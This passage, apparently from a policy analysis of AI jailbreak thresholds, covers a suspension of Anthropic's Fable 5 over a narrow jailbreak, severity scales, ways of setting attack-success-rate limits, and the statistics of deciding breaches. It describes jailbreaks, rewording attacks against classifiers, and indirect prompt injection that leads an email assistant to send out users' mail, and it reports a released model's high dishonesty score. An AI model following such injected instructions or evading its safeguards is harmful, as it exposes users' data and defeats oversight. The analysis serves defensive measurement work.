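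The comparison is good evidence for Anthropic's position, but it has gaps. The company ran it after reading Amazon's report, so it knew which flaws to look for. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising it in the right file, and Anthropic doesn't say how much code it showed each model or how many attempts it allowed. If the weaker models had more guidance than Fable 5 did, their success is weaker evidence of what an attacker could have done with them. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong, but it mentions no outside check of the model comparison.

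The exploit code is harder to fit into Anthropic's account. After the model returned, Anthropic published a more detailed description of its safeguards, which lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category Fable 5 is meant to block. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find belongs to the low-risk category. So at least one output was of a type the safeguards should have stopped, even if the exploit was easy to write.

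The two sides applied different tests. In Sacks's account, the safeguard's failure was itself the problem to fix. Anthropic considered what the attacker had gained from the failure and concluded that it was nothing. Only a rule based on the first test would have required action on 11 June.

Anthropic's best argument against the first test, a limit of zero narrow jailbreaks, is that developers would almost always fail it. The company suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and it wrote that recalling models over narrow ones would essentially halt all new releases across the industry.

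In the government's favour, officials had about a day to decide, and a narrow jailbreak can look like the first sign of a broader one. They could not have known on Friday evening that the technique led only to minor flaws. That would justify a short restriction while someone checked, but the company needs to know what it must show for the restriction to end. Anthropic's description of the letter suggests that it set no such condition.

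### The fix and what it cost

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

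The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it shows that the repair worked against the attack that prompted it. An attacker who knows about the new classifier would change the wording, and Anthropic gives no result for such adaptive attacks. FAR.AI tested the repaired model in July and found no universal jailbreak, which is some evidence that the safeguards held up more generally, though it also left out adaptive methods.

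Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Outsiders therefore know how much of the technique the classifier blocks, but not whether it flags one extra coding request in 10,000 or one in 50. Operators who report a fix should publish the block rate and the false-positive rate for the same version of the system, because a classifier can achieve a high block rate by blocking almost everything.

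The fix looks odd because requests blocked by the new classifier fall back to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, a user turned away from Fable 5 may get much the same answer. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the classifier took little away from them, while also turning away programmers with harmless requests.

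On 26 June the government allowed some "trusted" US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

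According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols, standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The published terms include no success rate that Fable 5 had to meet. Another developer could not tell from them how serious a jailbreak would have to be to start a similar suspension, or how good a repair would have to be to end it.

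Anthropic made a related complaint in its 30 June announcement. It wrote that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings were most urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It proposed to write such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The result, which Anthropic calls an early draft, is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level.

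The first axis is capability gain, meaning how far a successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if its output matches a domain expert's, or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

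The second axis is breadth, the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

The third, ease of weaponisation, is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that works with a single prompt scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain depends on how useful the output is to someone skilled in hacking. A technique that anyone can copy from a web page but that produces only beginner's material would score high on ease and low on gain.

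The last axis is discoverability. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero. If a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and somebody leaks it a week later, the score goes from zero to the maximum even though the model hasn't changed, and the operator has to rate the jailbreak again.

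Raters may raise but not lower the provisional level. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: a single output serious enough to require a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other open findings. The first addresses a weakness in the sum, since a technique that worked only once would score zero for breadth even if that success was disastrous.

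The ban on lowering the level stops anyone from reducing the rating once the scores are added up, but someone who wants a lower level can still argue for lower individual scores beforehand. The most important dispute is whether capability gain is zero or one, because at zero the other three axes don't count. A company that grades jailbreaks of its own product has an obvious interest in a zero. The draft also leaves unclear whether a rater may still raise the level of a finding whose scoring has stopped at zero.

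### The Log4Shell example and the comparison with CVSS

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, which became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw at that time. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third example, someone does the same with a model today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, but the severity differs because of what other tools can find.

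By contrast, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws, gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage that does. Log4Shell received a 10 and still has that score, because the flaw is just as dangerous to a machine that still runs the old software. CJS rates the difference that a model makes to someone looking for a flaw, so a CJS level needs a date and a list of the tools that the raters used for comparison. Without them, nobody can check the level or tell when it is out of date.

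Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks, like software flaws, need a common score because no one will ever eliminate them completely and organisations have to decide which to deal with first. The analogy is weaker when raters have to identify what they are scoring. A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a program, and a patch removes it from every machine that installs the update. A jailbreak has no such boundaries, so if an attacker rewords a prompt after a fix and it works again, one rater may call it the old jailbreak and another a new one with its own discoverability score.

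0din.ai's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework*, an older scale modelled on CVSS, rates jailbreak techniques across models, topics and scenarios. On such a scale, a technique is rated more severe if it works on many companies' models. By contrast, a CJS rating may be lower if an attacker can get the same help from other models, since that reduces the capability gain.

FAR.AI warns in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with scanners, public hacking tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't specify whether these include a competitor's jailbroken model. If they do, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at all the others, and every developer could point to the rest as a reason not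 to act. The safer rule is to count only what other models provide without a jailbreak, which is the comparison Anthropic made on 12 June.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cybersecurity. Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These closely match Anthropic's four axes, as expected given that Anthropic is a Forum member. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

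The main difference is how the ratings combine. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each factor gets a rating from 0 to 3, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the total. This keeps a jailbreak that gives attackers little from reaching the top of the scale just because it is public and easy to use, and keeps one that gives them a great deal from dropping to the bottom just because it is obscure. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain fixes the level only when it is zero, which makes the level zero. Above that, the other three axes add to the sum.

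| | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | Frontier Model Forum framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak provides | Capability gain; breadth of capability gain | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How soon others could use it | Ease of weaponisation; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Scoring | Four scores added to give a level from 0 to 4 | Four ratings from 0 to 3 |
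| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring at CJS-0 | Floor and ceiling for the total |
| Discretion | Raters may raise the level but not lower it | Not described by Kumari |

Limiting the total by capability gain makes sense if the main danger is that a model gives criminals skills they lack. It also makes the whole rating depend on the hardest of the four judgements. Two raters can quickly agree on whether a technique is public, but to agree on capability gain they have to know what current tools can do, test other models fairly and estimate how much time an expert would save.

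Neither scale suits the invented email assistant very well. An attacker who plants a hidden instruction in a document wants the victim's mail, which the assistant can already access, rather than expertise from the model. Kumari cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and this fits the assistant better. Its operator could keep the axes for breadth, ease and discoverability but replace capability gain with the amount and sensitivity of mail a successful attack can reach.

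### One jailbreak on both scales

In a hypothetical example, a prompt makes a coding model search any program for a dozen kinds of flaw. The prompt works on the first try, needs no skill, and is posted on a popular forum. In case A, the model finds only flaws that free scanners also find. In case B, the same prompt leads the model to reliably find critical flaws that no other tool can, performing at the level of the best human experts.

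| Criterion | Case A, CJS | Case A, Forum | Case B, CJS | Case B, Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | not scored | 3 | highest | 3 |
| Ease of use | not scored | 3 | highest | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | not scored | 3 | highest | 3 |
| Result | CJS-0 | held down by capability gain | CJS-4 | top of the scale |

Case A would look alarming in a test that measured only ASR, because the prompt works every time, but both scales treat it as minor. Case B has the same success rate and receives the highest possible rating. An operator who used only a severity scale would ignore case A, but it may still deserve attention, because a prompt that defeats a classifier every time suggests a general weakness in the classifier.

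As Anthropic describes it, the Fable 5 finding is in the same position as case A. If weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, the capability gain was zero and the finding would be rated CJS-0, even if a Chinese-linked group had also found the technique. If the weaker models needed help that Fable 5 did not, the gain would be at least slightly above zero, and breadth, ease and discoverability would also affect the rating. With the scale, both sides would have known on 12 June which question to argue about, but the answer depended on tests that Anthropic reported more than two weeks later.

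A severity level would not have determined their response either. The Forum's framework, as Kumari describes it, ranks jailbreaks so that organisations can decide which to fix first, and she mentions no action that a rating requires. Anthropic makes one specific promise, which is to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic sets no time limit for confirming the severity, and it attaches no deadline or required action to CJS-1, CJS-2 or CJS-3.

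An operator who adopts either scale therefore has to add an action for each level, a person with the authority to take it, and a deadline that starts when the report arrives. If the deadline starts only when the rating is final, a dispute over capability gain can postpone the action indefinitely. The operator could give each new report a provisional level within a few hours, act on that level, and relax the restriction if later tests show that the jailbreak gives attackers no new capability.

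## Choosing the number

Severity ratings help with single findings, but routine tests still need a numerical limit. The 1% limit for the hypothetical email assistant was only a placeholder. To replace it, the operator could work back from the harm it is willing to accept, match what similar systems achieve, start from the assistant's own past results, or adopt a round number by convention. These methods can give limits for the same product that differ by more than a factor of 100.

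### Working back from tolerable harm

If one in 100,000 of the invented assistant's 10 million daily documents carries an attack, it faces 100 attacks a day, or 3,000 in a 30-day month. A 1% ASR would then mean one mail theft a day. If the company can tolerate only one a month, the limit is:

limit = tolerated successes ÷ expected attacks = 1 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.033%

The main advantage of this method over simply setting a 1% limit is that people can dispute the inputs. A customer who thinks one theft a month is too many, or an engineer who thinks there are 500 attacks a day, can recalculate the limit.

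The number of attacks is the hardest input to pin down, and the limit depends heavily on it:

| Attacks per day | Thefts per month at an ASR of 1% | Limit for one theft a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.33% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.033% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.0033% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.00033% |

The operator could estimate the number of attacks a day by having people inspect a random sample of documents. But a sample of a million would contain only about ten attacks, and a count of ten could mean anywhere from about 48 to 184 attacks a day, which puts the limit anywhere from 0.07% down to 0.02%. Few customers would let the company's staff read that many of their documents anyway. Counting the attacks that the classifier catches is much easier, but it leaves out the ones the classifier misses.

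Attackers can also change the number of attacks whenever they like. If someone mails 10,000 malicious documents in one day, more than the assistant normally receives in three months, about three of them would succeed at an ASR of 0.033%. One remedy is to set the limit in expected thefts per month and recalculate when the volume changes. At an ASR of 0.02%, 100 attacks a day lead to 0.6 thefts a month, while 1,000 a day lead to six, which would breach the limit even though the assistant is no easier to fool than before.

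Requiring an average of one theft a month is also weaker than requiring at most one. If thefts happen independently, about 26% of months will have two or more. For a 95% chance of at most one theft in a given month, the average has to fall to about 0.36 and the limit to 0.012%. These figures are optimistic, because thefts aren't independent when a thief who finds a working document sends it again.

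The calculation so far treats all thefts alike. Suppose that 99 in 100 cost the customer $1,000, and the hundredth, from a law firm or a hospital, costs $5 million. The average loss is then about $51,000, almost all of it from the rare case. A company that tolerates $51,000 of expected losses a month can allow one theft a month. If it switches off automatic sending for its most sensitive customers, the average falls to $1,000, and the same budget allows 51 thefts a month, or an ASR of 1.7%. But the company sets the budget and its customers bear the losses, so the company has an incentive to set it high.

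The method can also produce a limit that no current model meets. In the tests that Schneier quotes, 0.2% of single attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5, six times the 0.033% limit. Attacks in ordinary malicious mail may be less sophisticated, so the real gap could be smaller. If the gap is real, the company should change the product before loosening the limit, for example by making the assistant ask the user before sending anything to a new address. This would prevent many thefts, although the model would be just as easy to fool.

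### Turning red-team effort into expected harm

An attack count is less useful when the attackers are a chatbot's own users, who can keep trying for weeks. It matters more whether the safeguards delay these users long enough that they give up. Clymer and colleagues use that delay to estimate harm, and the estimate supports a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, following the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

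Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfill after a given time spent trying to get past the safeguards.

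Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. In the main test, a tester who would have lost an account keeps working, and the developer adds that delay to the tester's time. The developer then combines the curves into E(r), the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a probability distribution over times because attackers differ.

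The next step concerns novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts estimate a novice's chance of causing the harm after a given time with an unprotected model. If a novice makes Q requests a week, r requests take r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance without safeguards after r/Q weeks

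The expected harm per year is then:

harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The developer does the calculation once with the protected assistant and once without it. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, which must stay below the threshold T.

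In an invented example, 20 novices a year each give up after exactly ten weeks, each success causes $100 million of damage, and T is $15 million a year.

| Situation | Chance of success in ten weeks | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.4% | $8 million | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | $100 million | $92 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | $20 million | $12 million |
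| Same safeguards, after testers find a faster jailbreak | 3% | $60 million | $52 million |

With working safeguards, novices spend six of their ten weeks getting past them, so they make only as much progress as they would in four weeks with an unprotected model. The assistant adds $12 million of expected harm, and the developer can release it. The faster jailbreak cuts the time spent getting past the safeguards to two weeks and raises the added harm to $52 million, so the developer has to act.

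The estimate stays current because the red team keeps working after release. Clymer and colleagues would let testers spend months searching for jailbreaks, follow new methods online, and buy jailbreaks on black markets with a budget like a novice's. Each discovery changes the curves and therefore the estimate. Repairs may take up to a month, so the developer acts on a forecast. The estimate must stay below T throughout the coming month, even if every safeguard suddenly stops working.

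If the testers are unskilled or unmotivated, E(r) will be too long and the estimated harm too low. The paper therefore recommends hiring people more skilled than the novices they stand in for, paying them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. A tester with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request at once, whereas a real novice can use only a few answers a day and may lose the jailbreak when the next daily update runs. To correct for this difference, the paper has the developer also run the update during the test whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests.

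The method doesn't determine T. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting the risk levels in a developer's own policy into numbers, and aiming for no more risk than an unprotected but less capable model would pose. Someone still has to decide how much risk from the weaker model is acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says only that misuse risk should be "tolerably low".

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has much data on how many novices attempt large-scale harm each year or how long they persist. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, although a well-known jailbreak might attract more people. Cautious inputs help avoid underestimates, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf". They leave open how to handle harms that someone could cause within days or with only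 a few requests.

In the invented example, the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every row equally, so errors in them don't affect the ratio between rows. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the new jailbreak has tripled the expected harm from novices who use the assistant, but much less confident that the harm added by the assistant was below $15 million to begin with.

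### Matching what similar systems achieve

Since 2018, Google has set a fixed limit on the attack success rate for face and fingerprint unlocking on Android phones. The software behind these features learns from examples, as a language model does, and people attack it with photographs, masks and moulded fingerprints. The share of these attacks that unlock the phone, called the spoof acceptance rate, can be at most 7% for the strongest class of sensor.

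Mohan (2018) explains in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that most fingerprint sensors already had a rate of about 7%, which made it a suitable starting standard for other kinds of sensor too. Google chose a typical rate, and manufacturers can meet a limit based on existing products. A limit set at the best result would have put nearly every manufacturer in breach, and that result may be partly due to a lucky test.

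The disadvantage is that a typical result may not be good enough. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics thought a sensor should be closer to 1% to count as strong, and that Google avoided the question of why its top class allowed so many fakes to succeed. Mohan expected that the limit might fall as sensors improved. It is still 7% in Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, and the version 16 changes listed in Android (2025) don't affect it. A limit based on peers' results tightens only if someone updates it as those results improve.

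Android now has three classes, and the rate determines what a sensor may do:

| Class | Spoof acceptance rate | When the phone asks for the PIN, pattern or password | Use by apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, formerly "strong" | up to 7% | after 72 hours at most | allowed |
| 2, formerly "weak" | 7–20% | after 24 hours at most, and after 4 idle hours or 3 failed attempts | allowed, but can't release an app's protected keys |
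| 1, formerly "convenience" | 20–30% | same as Class 2 | not allowed |

A sensor that exceeds the 7% limit can still unlock the phone, but it loses some functions. This makes the limit easier to enforce than a ban would be, because a manufacturer whose sensor has a 9% rate doesn't lose the whole product.

The 40% limit is also stricter than it sounds. For each kind of fake face, testers first search for the angle at which it works best, then count only attempts from that angle. They repeat this with at least ten people and at least ten attempts each. No kind of fake may succeed more than 40% of the time, so a sensor that resists nine kinds but fails completely against a tenth doesn't pass. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* adds that an independent laboratory has to test the device.

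Android says it will add new kinds of spoof to the test as they become practical, which makes the same 7% harder to meet. A manufacturer that releases a sensor with no publicly known attack has to devise a reasonable test itself. These rules determine whether a device counts as compatible with Android, so they work as a release gate. Android's measurement guidance sets no procedure for phones already sold, and a new mask that fools millions of them would not automatically move their sensors to a lower class.

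Android's 7% figure would be far too high for the hypothetical email assistant. To spoof a phone, a thief needs the phone itself and a usable copy of the owner's face or fingerprint, so few phones are ever attacked this way. The assistant faces 100 attacks a day, so a 7% success rate would mean seven thefts a day. Claude Opus 5 is a much closer comparison, but even its 0.2% rate would mean six thefts a month.

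### Starting from the system's own past results

An operator with a history of tests can set the limit just above the system's normal rate. Suppose the invented assistant's weekly tests over the past six months averaged four successes in 1,000 documents, or 0.4%. The weekly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about two. A limit three standard deviations above the average allows ten successes, the same 1% as in the existing rule. If the underlying rate stayed the same, the weekly count would exceed this limit about once in seven years.

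The operator doesn't need to estimate how many attackers there are or how much damage they do, and a sudden rise in the attack success rate after a model update will show up within a week. xAI's June 2026 framework includes a version of this idea without numbers, under which xAI may re-evaluate a model if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has materially changed.

However, setting a limit from past results presumes that those results were acceptable. At 100 attacks a day, the assistant's normal 0.4% already means 12 thefts a month. The limit can also loosen as the system gets worse. If the operator recalculates the baseline every quarter and the average creeps up to 0.7%, the same formula gives a limit of about 1.5%. To prevent this, the operator can let the baseline fall but require a separate decision to raise it. A new product has no history to start from,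 and replacing part of the attack set can move the average even when the assistant stays the same.

### Adopting a round number: xAI's one in 20

A conventional figure is quick to agree on and easy to remember, but often nobody can explain it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, published such a limit in 2025 and dropped it within a year.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had "X%" in place of each limit, followed by an example value. The examples applied to tests of knowledge, skill and honesty, not to attack success. For a test of practical virology, the example was 15%, next to average scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language models. Readers could at least see how strict each example was. The safeguards would count as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the final limits.

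In August, xAI (2025) replaced the table with two conditions for deployment. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie. The MASK limit matched the draft's example value. xAI did not explain either number. It said it planned to add limits for other tests, and repeated both the limits and the plan in December.

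Neither limit appears in xAI's framework of 30 June 2026, which contains no numerical rates and gives no reason for dropping them. xAI now compares each risk with a set of tiers, adds a safety margin and makes an overall judgement on the evidence. Some of the framework's terms come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may explain its new structure.

AI Lab Watch complained that the August version didn't specify whether the 1 in 20 threshold included jailbreaks. Including them makes a very large difference, because a model can refuse every plainly worded request and still answer most of them after a universal jailbreak. xAI had evidently tested for jailbreaks, since its model card for Grok 4 reported answer rates of 0% or 1% on harmful queries even with them. But the December version kept the rule's wording.

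The rule had another gap because it applied to the average over all restricted queries. xAI listed several critical steps towards a weapon, such as planning an attack and obtaining materials. If the queries covered five steps equally, a model could refuse every query on four steps, answer 24% on the fifth, and pass with an average of 4.8%. Android's 40% cap on any single kind of fake addresses the same problem, though loosely.

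A limit is also easy to set aside when no one has explained how it was derived. About a week after the August framework came out, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, far above the 50% limit. xAI argued in the model card that the risk was low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and people would use it mainly for coding. The framework did allow for releases whose benefits outweighed the risks identified by a test. But since xAI had never explained what harm the 50% limit was meant to prevent, outsiders could not judge how serious the excess was.

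Even so, outsiders could notice the excess only because the number was published. Under the 2026 framework, they could not tell whether a model had failed without knowing how xAI's staff weighed the evidence. An arbitrary limit can therefore be better than none, as long as it comes with test conditions and someone revises it once there is evidence about harm.

### A limit for the email assistant

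For the invented assistant, with 100 attacks a day, the four methods give these results:

| Method | Limit | Expected thefts per month at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm of one theft a month | 0.033% | 1 |
| Best published result, from Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 6 |
| Own average of 0.4% plus a margin for chance | 1% | 30 |
| Convention of 1 in 20 | 5% | 150 |

The company has decided to tolerate at most one theft a month, so only the 0.033% limit is consistent with that aim. The 1% limit is still useful as an alarm, because a result above it almost certainly means something has broken. The company can use both limits if it copies Android's structure and lets the rate determine what the assistant may do. The operator would measure the rate each time in a test environment with automatic sending fully switched on.

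| Attack success rate | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.033% | Send mail automatically to any address |
| Above 0.033% and up to 1% | Send automatically only to addresses the user has written to before |
| Above 1% | Write drafts only |

The assistant's usual rate of 0.4% puts it in the middle row. Under that row's restriction, a thief would have to control an address that the victim already writes to, and most senders of bulk mail don't. The restriction reduces thefts without lowering the measured ASR, and the company can keep most of the convenience while its engineers work on the model.

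To regain full sending rights, the assistant must show an attack success rate of 0.033% or less, but the weekly test of 1,000 documents is too small to establish that. One successful attack gives a rate of 0.1%, three times the limit, and a week with no successes would be common even if the true rate were 0.1%.

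## Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed

Every test covers only a sample of possible attacks, so a measured ASR is an estimate of the true one. Two tests of an unchanged system can give results on opposite sides of the threshold. The operator therefore has to decide, before the first result comes in, how much evidence counts as a breach.

### How much a test can show

Suppose a system has an ASR limit of 5%, and 3 of 100 attacks succeed. The measured ASR is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the result is consistent with a true rate well below the limit or well above it.

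Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many attempts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports margins of 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points either way for ASRs near 50% with 200 results, and 12 to 14 points at a lower level of aggregation. It gives cost as one reason for the small samples, because both the attacked model and the judge must generate text for each attempt.

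A test with no successes is easier to interpret. If the true ASR were 5%, the chance of n independent attempts all failing would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. After 59 failures in a row, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the ASR is below 5%. For low rates, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, so the operator would need about 9,000 attempts without a success to show that the invented email assistant is below its 0.033% limit. A weekly test of 1,000 documents with no successes shows only that the ASR is below 0.3%.

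An assistant with a true ASR of half the limit would still fail the longer test 78% of the time, because at least one of the 9,000 attempts would succeed. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a true ASR of about 0.0025%, a thirteenth of the limit. The operator could allow one successful attack, but would then need about 14,200 attempts for the same confidence.

The size of a test also determines how large an excess it can detect. Timm and colleagues use a standard formula for this when they estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to confirm a jailbreak:

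n = ((z₁√(τ(1 − τ)) + z₂√((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) ÷ δ)²

Here τ is the limit and δ is the excess worth detecting. With z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842, the test has a 5% chance of a false finding at the limit and an 80% chance of detecting the excess. It takes 103 attempts to tell a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%. By the same formula, it takes about 800 attempts to tell an ASR of 2% from one of 1%, and about 2,800 to tell 1.5% from 1%. The assistant's weekly test can therefore reliably detect a doubling of the permitted rate but not a 50% increase.

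### Attacks that resemble one another

These calculations assume that every attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is rarely true of a real attack set. Suppose the assistant's 1,000 documents use 20 techniques, with 50 documents for each. If a technique fools the assistant once, it will probably do so again, so the fiftieth document adds little information. A standard correction gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

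effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of documents per technique, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two documents that use the same technique. At ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 documents are equivalent to about 93 independent ones. At ρ = 1 they are equivalent to only 20, and a test with no successful attacks could not rule out that almost 14% of techniques work.

Repeating the same documents doesn't solve the problem. *The Great Pretender* (2026) models each harmful request as having its own chance of success, so repeated attempts are independent only once that chance is fixed. More repetitions measure one request more precisely but provide no information about the others. Nine clean weekly tests of the email assistant also don't count as 9,000 independent attempts. The operator replaces only a quarter of the documents each month, so those tests contain about 1,500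 different ones.

FAR.AI's cost estimates adjust for near-copies in a similar way. The adjustment depends on how many components two attacks share, so ten identical jailbreaks count as one. Timm and colleagues don't apply it to their confidence intervals for the number of universal jailbreaks. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, which gives such an interval of about 5% to 8%. That range is reasonable for random combinations of FAR.AI's 67 components but too narrow for attacks in general, because another team would have collected different components.

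One remedy is to resample whole groups. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that corrupt the memory of AI agents, calculates its intervals this way. It repeatedly draws test cases at random, keeping all the queries from a case together, and recalculates the ASR each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The assistant's operator could resample techniques in the same way, although an interval from only 20 techniques would still be rough.

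### Who bears the burden of proof

An operator with an interval can still choose between at least three rules:

- Estimate rule: act if the measured ASR exceeds the limit.
- Lower-bound rule: act only if the whole interval is above the limit.
- Upper-bound rule: act unless the whole interval is below the limit.

Suppose the limit is a 5% attack success rate and the test makes 100 attempts. If 3 attacks succeed, only the upper-bound rule requires action. If 7 succeed, the confidence interval runs from 2.9% to 13.9%, and the estimate rule requires action too because the estimated rate of 7% is above the limit. The upper-bound rule requires action after a single success, while the lower-bound rule doesn't require it until there are 11.

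The email assistant's rule, which triggers action at 11 or more successes in 1,000 attempts, is an estimate rule. The lower-bound rule would require 18 successes, and the upper-bound rule only 4. The table gives the chance that one weekly test triggers action, assuming attempts are independent.

| True ASR | Lower-bound rule | Estimate rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | almost 0% | 0.3% | 57% |
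| 1% | 1% | 42% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 2% | about 70% | 99% | almost 100% |

The lower-bound rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the system. At a true ASR of 1.5%, it would leave the assistant running after three tests in four. The upper-bound rule puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the system running, and would restrict the assistant in most weeks even at its normal ASR of 0.4%. The wording "if the ASR exceeds 1%" in a policy, with no further detail, probably means the estimate rule, but an operator who dislikes a result can argue for the lower bound afterwards.

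The choice of rule also affects how much testing the operator wants to do. Under the lower-bound rule, the operator is more likely to avoid remediation if the test is small. With a limit of 5% and 20 attempts, 3 successes would not trigger action, although the measured ASR is 15%. This rule therefore needs a minimum test size. Under the upper-bound rule, the operator has a reason to test more, because only a large test can show that the system is safe enough.

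The upper-bound rule suits permissions that could do a lot of harm if granted wrongly, such as permission to release the product or to let the assistant send mail to any address. For an alarm on a running product, the estimate rule is a reasonable compromise if the restriction causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. If the action is withdrawing a product that hospitals rely on, a false alarm could do serious harm, and the operator might want stronger evidence.

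The rule should also specify whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. The figure of 59 attempts comes from a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a 95% interval usually puts 2.5% at each end. With 1 success in 100 attempts, the one-sided upper bound is 4.7% and the upper end of the interval is 5.4%, so the same result can pass or fail a 5% limit depending on which is used.

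### Errors by the judge

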